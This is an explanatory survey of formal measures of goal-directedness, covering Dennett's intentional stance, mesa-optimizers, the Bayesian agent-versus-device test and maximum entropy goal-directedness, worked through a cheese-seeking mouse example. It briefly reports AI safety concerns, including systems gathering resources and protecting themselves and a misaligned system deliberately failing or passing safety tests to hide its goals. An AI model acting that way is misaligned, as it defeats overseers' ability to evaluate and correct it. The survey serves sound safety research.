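# Formal measures of goal-directedness and whether they describe behavior or mechanism

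## What "goal-directed" can mean and what a formal measure needs

A system is goal-directed when it pursues a goal, as a person does when looking for lost keys, a dog does when heading for its bowl, and perhaps a chess program does when playing for mate. People constantly attribute goals to one another, and economics and psychology both depend on this. In the twentieth century many theorists favored a "cybernetic" account, which treats having a goal as a property of how a whole system behaves. The philosopher Matthew Tugby traces that account to behaviourism. He argues that it has to refer to what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise, and that this is hard to do without circularity or counterexamples.

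AI researchers have since approached the problem mathematically, largely out of concern for safety. As Kenton, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Discovering Agents* (2022), a system that competently pursues a goal may go wrong in conditions its designers never anticipated, or may gather resources and protect itself because both help with so many goals. Finding such systems requires knowing what counts as one, and researchers do not all define them the same way.

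In the behavioral sense, goal-directedness is a property of what a system does or would do, whatever is inside it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees modestly qualifies. It turns the boiler on when the room is colder and off when the room is warm enough, so the temperature returns to 20 whether the room starts at 12 degrees or 17, or someone opens a window for a while. In the mechanistic sense, goal-directedness is a property of internal workings, such as a represented goal or a search over plans. The position of the dial might count as a represented goal, but nothing in the thermostat compares one course of action with another, so it fails on this stricter reading.

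Another question is whether describing a system in terms of goals is useful. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. It contrasts the thermostat with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which proposes moves straight from the board position and plays at a high level even without the full program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "It wants to win at Go" is short and a good guide to its moves. The goal description is therefore very useful here, even though nobody programmed a search into the network.

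The opposite case is easy to construct. Replace the thermostat with a computer that stores a target temperature, simulates the next hour under every possible heating schedule and picks the best one. Then cut the wire to the boiler. The search runs exactly as before and the room goes cold. (An observer who monitored the signals on the dead wire could still predict them from the goal, so a good deal hangs on where one draws the edge of the system.)

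Many writers do not distinguish how a system behaves from whether it is useful to describe it as having goals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, roughly equates the behavioral understanding with predicting a system by the "intentional stance". The two often go together, but Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who named the stance, also gave the best reason for distinguishing them.

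### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. Someone taking the physical stance would trace the electricity through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Someone taking the design stance would assume that the program runs as its designers intended and follow its instructions, but the best chess programs were already too complex to predict this way. Someone taking the intentional stance would treat the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and ask which move is most rational given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the machine has. Dennett noted that people do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, people can predict that it will go toward the cheese without knowing anything about maze experiments.

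A decade later, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in steps in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The prediction is that the object will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the object is seen to make mistakes.

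One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. Dennett's own example was the lectern in front of him, which can be described as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. A perfect match between behavior and a goal is therefore not enough, and attributing the goal must also yield predictions that the predictor did not already have.

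That answer seems to make having goals depend on how clever the observer is. In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he was discouraging a subjective reading, arguing that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would succeed is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle in a stockbroker placing an order by telephone. They would miss a real pattern if they did not also notice that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order. Other philosophers and AI researchers still dispute how objective this makes the attribution of goals.

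Dennett thought we could attribute a goal to a system without first finding it inside. He separated two empirical claims. He thought it beyond serious doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behavior, and likely but unproven that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. On his account, we first find that the stance works on an object, then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. But the ways a system interacts with its surroundings do constrain its internal organization. The same simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it had eyes, a grasp of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would need so much internal organization that it would hardly work anywhere but in heating rooms.

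### Search for an explicit objective

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, the mechanistic usage goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on which algorithm it physically runs. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's stance as one of the alternatives.

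Behavior can fit more than one objective, which is the reason for looking inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which a trained system's internal search actually uses, from the behavioral objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior. In their toy example, a program learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the program's training behavior equally well. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

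That example alone doesn't justify looking inside the system, because a tester can learn the answer by trying blue doors, and the behavioral sense already covers what a system would do in new situations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give better reasons in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. Worse, a system whose goals differ from its designers' might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, because doing so serves those goals. The tester then can't be sure that the test includes a situation that would reveal them.

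The search-based definition also has problems. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but they concede that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. They count human brains as optimizers, yet it is doubtful that any part of the brain stores an explicit objective function, so a strict reading of the definition could exclude humans. Looser mechanistic accounts require only that something inside the system represent the goal and help steer the system's behavior.

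### A mouse and some vocabulary

The formal work needs a simpler setting than mazes and brains, such as this example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). A mouse sits in the middle of three squares in a row. Cheese lies in the left or the right square with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then moves one square left or right. The cheese's position is S, the mouse's move is D, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese.

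A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation the system can observe. This mouse can observe two situations, so two numbers specify its policy: the probability that it goes right when the cheese is on the left, and the probability that it goes right when the cheese is on the right. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues give +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If a policy gets the cheese with probability *p*, its expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), or 2*p* − 1. Five example mice illustrate the range.

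| Mouse | Chance of going right, cheese on left | Chance of going right, cheese on right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Expected utility alone is a poor measure of goal-directedness. A mouse that moves at random and one that always goes right do equally badly at getting cheese, though the first is completely unpredictable and the second completely predictable. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the worst possible score, but its behavior doesn't seem accidental.

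Longer tasks need a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. Later rewards are usually discounted so that they count for less. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't affect those probabilities. The one-move mouse is about the smallest example of such a process.

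Some of the definitions also need causes. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Here an arrow runs from S to D, because the mouse responds to where the cheese is, and arrows run from both S and D to T. The probability of any complete course of events is then a product with one factor for each variable:

P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

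An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what else changes. Because the mouse always goes to the cheese, an onlooker who sees it go right can conclude that the cheese is on the right. If the onlooker instead puts the mouse in the right-hand square, its position carries no information about the cheese, and it gets the cheese only half the time. In the formula, this intervention deletes the factor P(D | S) and leaves the others unchanged. An experimenter can also intervene on a factor itself, for example by placing the cheese on the right in nine trials out of ten, and then watch whether the mouse's policy changes.

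### Four decisions behind any measure

Turning one of these senses into a formula requires deciding what data to use. Suppose the cheese is on the right in the first three trials, a one-in-eight chance. The mouse that always goes to the cheese and the mouse that always goes right then produce identical records, so no calculation on those records can distinguish them. A measure that takes the whole policy as input can. Some other measures require interventions, and others require access to the system's internals. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, compared a language model's moves through a grid with the best available moves, and also trained small classifiers to read the goal's location from the model's internal activity.

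A formal measure also needs an alternative explanation to compare with the goal, since behavior that fits a goal may fit something else just as well. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path with less effort than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which, as Orseau and colleagues point out, leaves the parabola to be explained. For the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues use random movement as the baseline, which any steady preference for cheese will beat. A plain rule such as "go right if the cheese is on the right, otherwise go left" is harder to beat. It is hardly longer than "get the cheese", so comparing against it puts even the perfect cheese-seeker back in the same position as the thermostat.

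A formal measure also has to limit the list of candidate goals, or every system will count as goal-directed. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any system, even a brick, perfectly optimizes the objective that scores 1 for doing whatever the system in fact does and 0 for anything else. The mouse that always goes right is hopeless at getting cheese but flawless at reaching the right-hand square, so whether it counts as goal-directed depends on whether the list includes reaching squares. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) adds that the mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and might want to eat it now or have it for later. A test in three squares does not distinguish these goals.

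Finally, measures differ in the form of their answer. The search-based definition gives a yes or a no, whereas a graded measure can place the 80 percent mouse between the random one and the perfect one. A measure can also give a probability. A 0.9 probability that a mouse is an agent means we can be fairly confident about which of two categories it belongs to, but it doesn't measure how strongly the mouse pursues anything.

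Four definitions differ on these decisions. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to compute how likely it is that observed behavior comes from an agent optimizing some function rather than from a device, a system described directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs. MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better the hypothesis of a goal predicts a policy than random guessing does. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of configurations from many starting points, despite disturbances along the way.

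## Classifying systems as agents or devices by Bayes' rule

Dennett thought it was an objective fact that the intentional stance works better on some things than on others, but he gave no way to measure how much better. Orseau and colleagues propose a calculation in which an observer writes down one set of hypotheses where the system reacts to its inputs by some rule and another where it pursues some goal, then works out which set made the observed behavior more probable. This is a behavioral test, because it uses only a record of inputs and outputs. The result is a probability that depends on the observer and their hypotheses, which is why they call their definition of agency "relative" in the paper's subtitle.

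At each step in the record, the system receives an input *x* and returns an output *y*, each from a finite list. For the mouse, *x* is the side the cheese is on and *y* is the move.

### Devices

A device is any function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. The observer doesn't know which device might be at work, so the calculation averages over many of them:

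M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device *d* would produce the whole sequence of outputs in response to the inputs. The weight w_d is how plausible the observer found that device beforehand, and the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. It gives any behavior at least w_d times the probability that device *d* gives it. For example, if a device with a weight of 1/1000 predicts the behavior perfectly, the mixture gives that behavior a probability of at least 1/1000, however long the record grows.

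Orseau and colleagues present devices as the counterpart of Dennett's physical stance. But their devices are rules such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right", which are not derived from the laws of physics. Describing a system by such rules looks more like the design stance, which the paper leaves out.

### Agents

Agents are harder to model because an observer cannot predict what a system will do from its goal alone. Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the problem by inferring the reward that would explain observed behavior. Orseau and colleagues use a Bayesian version of this inverse problem to estimate the probability that a system has a goal at all.

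For each candidate utility function *u*, the observer first solves the planning problem by scoring each action on the utility expected at the next step plus the discounted value expected from later steps. One or more actions score highest. The observer can also model an agent that is uncertain about its environment. Such an agent starts with several possible environments and updates on what it sees, and its actions are scored given its current beliefs.

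Agents also make mistakes, so the model uses "epsilon-greedy" policies. Such a policy takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε:

- probability of a particular best action = (1 − ε) / B
- probability of a particular other action = ε / (A − B)

A is the number of available actions and B is the number that tie for best. Dividing by B prevents a goal that many actions satisfy from counting as a good explanation of whatever the system does. If a utility function assigns every action the same value, all the actions tie for best, and the goal predicts the system's action no better than a uniform guess.

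This is a crude model of error, since it makes every mistake equally likely, however serious. A chess player who fits it would be as likely to give away the queen as to play the second-best move. MacDermott and colleagues, who regard this work as the closest predecessor of their own, replace the error model with one derived from the principle of maximum entropy.

The observer doesn't know ε either, and so averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. When there are two actions and exactly one is best, as for the mouse, the average comes to

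π_u(y | x) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where T is the number of steps, *k* is the number of times the system took the best action, and C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* steps out of T. A second average then runs over the candidate goals, usually with equal weights w_u if the list is finite:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

Finally, Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

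P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

### The mouse again

The mouse is not one of their examples, but the formulas apply to it directly. Suppose getting the cheese is the only candidate goal, and each device has one probability of going right when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right, with all values of these probabilities equally plausible beforehand. This is a small version of the device mixture in their experiments. If the mouse goes left *a* times and right *b* times with the cheese in a given position, that position contributes a factor of a! × b! / (a + b + 1)! to M_d.

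Suppose the cheese is on the right in ten trials and the mouse goes right every time. The agent mixture gives this record a probability of 1/11. The device mixture gives it 10!/11!, which is also 1/11, so the probability of "agent" is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 after more trials of the same kind, because the two formulas are identical when there is only one context.

Now suppose the cheese is on each side five times and the mouse always goes to it. The agent mixture still gives this behavior a probability of 1/11. The device mixture gives 5!/6! = 1/6 for the behavior on each side, and so 1/36 for both sides together. The probability of "agent" is (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47, or about 0.77. The agent hypothesis has only one unknown, the error rate, so successes with the cheese on the left raise the probability of success on the right. Under the device hypothesis, the observer has to learn a separate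 unknown for each side.

The same calculation works for the other mice.

| Mouse, with the cheese five times on each side | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Goes to the cheese four times out of five on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 0.65 |
| Moves at random (say, to the cheese three times on one side and twice on the other) | 1/2772 | 1/3600 | 0.57 |
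| Always goes right | 1/2772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |

The test clearly separates the mouse that always goes right from the mouse that always goes to the cheese. But if the list of goals also includes "reach the right-hand square", both mice score 0.62.

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because ε ranges up to 1, and a system with ε = 1 still counts as an agent even though it never takes the best action. In the usual definition of an epsilon-greedy policy, ε is the chance of choosing at random from all the actions, including the best one. Orseau and colleagues changed the definition so that the average over ε would have a simple formula. Under the usual definition, the mouse that avoids the cheese would score about 0.003.

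The mouse that moves at random comes out slightly more likely to be an agent than a device, because the agent hypotheses include random movement (ε = 0.5) and need only one unknown to describe it, while the device hypotheses need two. A probability of agency slightly above one half therefore doesn't show that the cheese affects how the mouse moves.

### Can a simple behavior count as evidence?

Kenton and colleagues object that the approach fails in small settings. They read it as a test of compression, in which a system is an agent if naming its goal shortens the description of its behavior. If the system has only a few possible behaviors, such as a single choice between two options, the plain description is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it.

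They are entirely correct about the mouse with cheese always on the right, since no amount of data moves the probability from 0.5. If the cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, evidence builds up slowly. After *n* perfect trials on each side, the odds in favor of "agent" are (n + 1)² / (2n + 1), and it takes nearly 400 trials in all to reach a probability of 0.99. Even this result assumes devices that treat the two sides separately. If the observer instead considers four rules (always left, always right, approach, avoid) with one error rate for both sides, the probability that a perfect mouse is an agent never exceeds 2/3.

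So the objection limits where the test is useful. This limit matters because a person deciding whether to press a button may care a great deal about the result. The objection weakens as the number of possible rules grows much faster than the number of plausible goals.

Kenton and colleagues also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its outputs happen to suit a goal. Their example is a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. But a rock's output never varies, and a device description handles constant output very well. A machine that replays a recorded route to a goal is a harder case, because if the replay works, its observed behavior is the same as that of a machine that planned the route, and it gets the same score.

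### Trajectories in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The experimenter supplied the triangle's moves, so the test measured only how well each kind of description fitted the path.

A device in this world reacts to its last move and to whatever is in the next cell in that direction, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic rules, or nearly 300 trillion. The agent mixture has just four goals, one for each balloon. Unlike the devices, though, the agents have access to their position on the map.

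The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln M_d and −ln M_g. A lower value means a better fit, and each difference of 1 between the two multiplies the odds in favor of the lower one by about 2.7.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes a slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
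| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Switches from one goal to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Most of these results match what people would say about the paths. Guessing uniformly among four moves would have scored 34.7 on the 25-step circling run, so the agent mixture did worse than guessing.

The direct route to a balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of "agent". The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. Evidence can also accumulate over a longer record, so a mediocre agent watched for a long time can score higher than an excellent one watched briefly.

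Wall-following is a less clear case than it appears from the numbers. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that an onlooker might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but argue that this impression fades once the onlooker sees how simple the rule behind the path is. They may be right, but the calculation could not have favored avoiding walls as a goal, because it was not among the four goals.

The goal-switching run needed an extra assumption. People often change their minds partway through a task, so Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step *t*. When no switch happens, this adds little to the agent mixture's score in the table, at most ln(t + 1). Without the assumption, the agent mixture scored 92.14 on this run, much worse than the device mixture's 64.49, and Bayes' rule would have classified the system as a device.

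Neither description predicts the random run of 100 steps well. Uniform guessing would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The formula still divides all the probability between "agent" and "device", and it gives "device" 0.92. A high probability of "device" can therefore mean either that a simple rule explains the behavior or that neither description does, and telling these cases apart requires the likelihoods.

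### Priors over every device and every goal

To apply the test to any system, an observer would need a weight for every possible device and every possible goal. Orseau and colleagues consider using the Solomonoff prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines this prior as the probability that a universal computer prints a given string when its program comes from coin flips. Coin flips produce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs get most of the weight. A device whose description is ℓ bits long therefore gets the weight w_d = 2^−ℓ.

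But a universal computer can run any program, including a planner, so one of the devices is a general planner followed by the description of a goal. This device behaves exactly like an agent with that goal, and its description is only *c* bits longer than the goal's, where *c* is the length of the planner. If goals also get weights according to their length, the same holds for every goal at once, so M_d is at least 2^−c × M_g. The odds in favor of "agent" can then never exceed 2^c to 1, whatever the system does and however long anyone watches it.

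How much this ceiling matters depends on the programming language. If a planner takes 1,000 bits to write, the ceiling is too high to have a noticeable effect. If the language includes a planner as a one-bit command, the choice of language alone prevents any system from scoring above 2/3.

The speed prior also takes running time into account. In the version that Filan and colleagues propose, a program's weight is 2^−ℓ divided by the number of steps it takes to produce the output. A device with a hidden planner therefore has a lower weight, because its planning takes steps. A million steps lower the weight about as much as 20 extra bits of length, and a trillion steps about as much as 40. The agent hypothesis keeps its weight, because the formula does not count the steps in its planning. The fixed ceiling no longer applies, and descriptions in terms of goals get a real advantage for systems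 whose behavior would take a lot of planning to work out.

Reducing the weight of devices for computing time, but not that of agents, may create the opposite problem, where everything starts to look like an agent. The observer can describe any device as an agent because, like the brick of Hubinger and colleagues, it perfectly optimizes the goal of doing exactly what it does. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example by giving a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. A 50-bit goal would then get the weight that a 100-bit goal had before. They don't derive the factor of two. The heavier penalty also applies equally to a complicated but genuine goal, such as running a hospital well, and a contrived goal of the same length.

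Nobody can settle the matter by running the full test. The Solomonoff prior is incomputable. Speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that neither their version nor Jürgen Schmidhuber's original can be computed in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the data). The gridworld experiments used neither kind of prior.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a result that shows how much depends on these weights. Suppose a theorist knows how a system would respond to any inputs and may attribute to it any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings, including false ones. For every deterministic system, the theorist can find a goal and a set of beliefs that make its behavior the only optimal one, by attributing to the system the belief that it will lose all chance of success if it ever behaves differently.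 Being optimal for some goal therefore does not set any special class of behaviors apart, which McGregor and colleagues call a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues.

The challenge is serious for attempts to identify agents by optimality alone. It is less serious for a test with sensible priors, because specifying the contrived goal requires specifying the whole behavior, and a prior that favors short descriptions gives that goal little weight. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to rank one attribution above another, and they suspect that explaining a real agent by such a belief would rarely, if ever, help. The test depends on its priors to rank attributions, so its results are only as credible as those priors.

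### Later uses

The formalism has been most useful where the list of goals is short and the question is specific. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied systems that stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, they trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program generally ran past it to the end. To distinguish such failures from incompetence, they defined goal misgeneralization as behavior that earns low reward in the new conditions and is more likely under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

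Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that kept going to the old location after the goal had moved scored 30 as a device and 14.1 as an agent (lower is better), so it counted as an agent with the wrong goal. A policy that had memorized one route and got stuck from a new starting point scored 69 as a device and 72 as an agent, giving it only a 0.07 probability of being an agent. They did not compute the mixtures for the video games. They warn that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the scheme.

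Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also wanted something easier to compute, and noted that Orseau and colleagues had tested their method only in small gridworlds. One of their measures is again a ratio of likelihoods. The numerator is the chance of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy, and the denominator is the chance of drawing the policy at random from all policies. They trained a classifier to estimate such ratios on 10,000 small decision processes with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, and policies rated as more goal-directed did so less often. This feature alone would not distinguish a triangle heading for a balloon from one running in circles, because both keep moving.

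The obstacles are greater for language models. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and if the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to each new environment. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

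## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The results of the Bayesian test depend on the weights that the observer gives to devices and goals. MacDermott and colleagues presented MEG, which does not use these weights, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They predict how a system would behave if it were pursuing a proposed utility function, then compare that prediction with its actual policy to measure how goal-directed the system is. They describe MEG as a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance.

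### What a utility function predicts

A utility function alone doesn't predict behavior, because a clumsy mouse and a skilled one may both want the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility a policy could reach. If the mouse's payoffs are +1 and −1, these levels run from −1 to 1.

Many policies can have the same expected utility. A mouse has an expected utility of 0.6 if it goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time whichever side the cheese is on, or if it goes to cheese on the right every time and cheese on the left 60 percent of the time. An observer who knows only the mouse's goal and its success rate has no reason to expect the lopsided pattern. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer should assume the most random policy that fits what is known. Entropy measures randomness. For a choice between two actions with probabilities *p*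 and 1 − *p*, it is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), using natural logarithms. The even-handed mouse has an entropy of 0.50 and the lopsided one an average of 0.34, so the observer should expect the even-handed one.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a justification that treats prediction as a game. An adversary picks the true distribution from those consistent with the data, and the predictor receives a penalty of −log *p* when an event it predicted with probability *p* occurs. Predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the expected penalty against this adversary.

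When there are several decisions, MEG uses causal entropy, which adds up the randomness of each choice given what the system could observe when making it. The ordinary entropy of the whole course of events would also include the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximizing it would favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, so the observer would expect the system to take risks that the utility function gives it no reason to take.

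For each attainable level of expected utility, the observer finds the most random policy that reaches it. Call the set of all these policies Π_U. The score of the actual policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions. Pa_D is what the system observes before decision D, and |D| is the number of available actions. The expectation E_π averages over the situations that the actual policy leads to and the actions it takes in them. The first logarithm is higher when π′ gives those actions more probability, and the second is the log probability of each action under a uniform guess.

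### Scores for the mouse

When there is only one decision, the most random policies all have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

The rationality parameter β determines how strongly the system favors actions with higher expected utility. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. When β is negative, it favors actions with lower expected utility.

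Take the mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8. The formula gives a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β) for approaching, which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. This policy's expected log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess scores log(1/2), or −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. (MacDermott and colleagues label the matching policy 0.8, but that is the probability of getting the cheese. Its expected utility is 0.6.)

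| Mouse | Expected utility | Best-fitting β | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes right scores the same as the random one, because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. The mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time gets only about 28 percent of the top score, because even a random mouse finds it half the time.

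This model of error is more realistic than the epsilon-greedy one. Suppose a chess player values the best move at 1, the second-best at 0.9 and giving away the queen at −1. With β = 3, the player is 1.35 times as likely to play the best move as the second-best, and about 400 times as likely to play the best move as to give away the queen.

Mistakes are still random in this model, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. Arghal and colleagues had a language model move through mazes to a goal square, and they placed a key that served no purpose in some of the mazes. About 97 percent of the language model's moves in those mazes were optimal, but 75 percent of the others went toward the key, a bias that random mistakes would not show.

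When an observer has recordings of the system but not its policy, MacDermott and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the recordings. They call this estimate unbiased, but it tends to be too high in small samples because the observer chooses β to fit the same data that produce the score. If a random mouse makes a single move, the estimate is the maximum of 0.69 whichever way it goes. If the mouse approaches the cheese in six trials out of ten, the estimate is 0.02. The error disappears as the data grow. Apart from this error, more trials of the same task don't raise the score, whereas the probability of "agent" in the Bayesian test can keep rising.

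### Computing the score in longer tasks

In a Markov decision process, the value of an action depends partly on what the system will do later, including its later mistakes. The soft Q-function takes this into account. At the last step, it is simply the expected utility of each action. The observer then works backward, using

Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′)) ]

where s′ is the next state. For a large positive β, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best next action. For a smaller one, it also gives credit for having several good actions to choose from. The soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q_t). MacDermott and colleagues prove that each attainable level of expected utility has exactly one most random policy, and that it always has this form. So the observer needs to search only over β.

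The algorithm starts with some value of β and computes the soft-optimal policy. It raises β if the actual policy earns more expected utility than the soft-optimal one, lowers β if it earns less, and repeats until the two match. The difference between their expected utilities equals the slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. For a perfectly optimal policy, the best β is infinite, so the algorithm approaches the score without reaching it.

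The actual policy enters the formula for the slope only through its expected utility, and every policy has a score of zero at β = 0. Two policies with the same expected utility therefore have the same accuracy at every β, and so the same MEG. Once the environment and the utility function are fixed, known-utility MEG only rescales performance. It is higher the further the policy's performance is from random, whether better or worse.

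The algorithm doesn't need an explicit causal model, but the observer must be able to run other policies in the environment to find out what a soft-optimal system would achieve there. Recordings of the original system aren't enough. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the computation may be intractable in large environments.

### Unknown goals and inverse reinforcement learning

The observer often doesn't know which utility function to propose. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unspecified way. The observer can then choose a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG that any of them achieves. Another option is to choose target variables and consider every utility function that depends only on them. For the mouse, if the target is whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively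 three utility functions: one that favors getting it, one that favors missing it and one that is indifferent. For a system that takes instructions, the target should include the instruction. Otherwise an assistant that fetches tea or coffee as requested would seem indifferent between the two.

Orseau and colleagues average over candidate goals, so adding implausible goals dilutes the plausible ones. MEG uses only the best candidate, so adding goals can never lower the score. Without some restriction on the goals, Hubinger and colleagues' brick would again count as a perfect optimizer. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by choosing target variables that exclude the system's own actions, so the score depends heavily on which variables are chosen.

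The algorithm for unknown goals adjusts the parameters of the utility function along with β. If the utility function is a neural network, the search may stop at a local maximum, so the result is a lower bound on MEG.

Much of this mathematics comes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, Brian Ziebart's method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. The user first chooses features, such as the distance a driver covers and the number of collisions. The method then finds the most random policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's. Solving this problem produces a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum serves as the inferred reward. In the basic version, the reward therefore has to be linear in the features.

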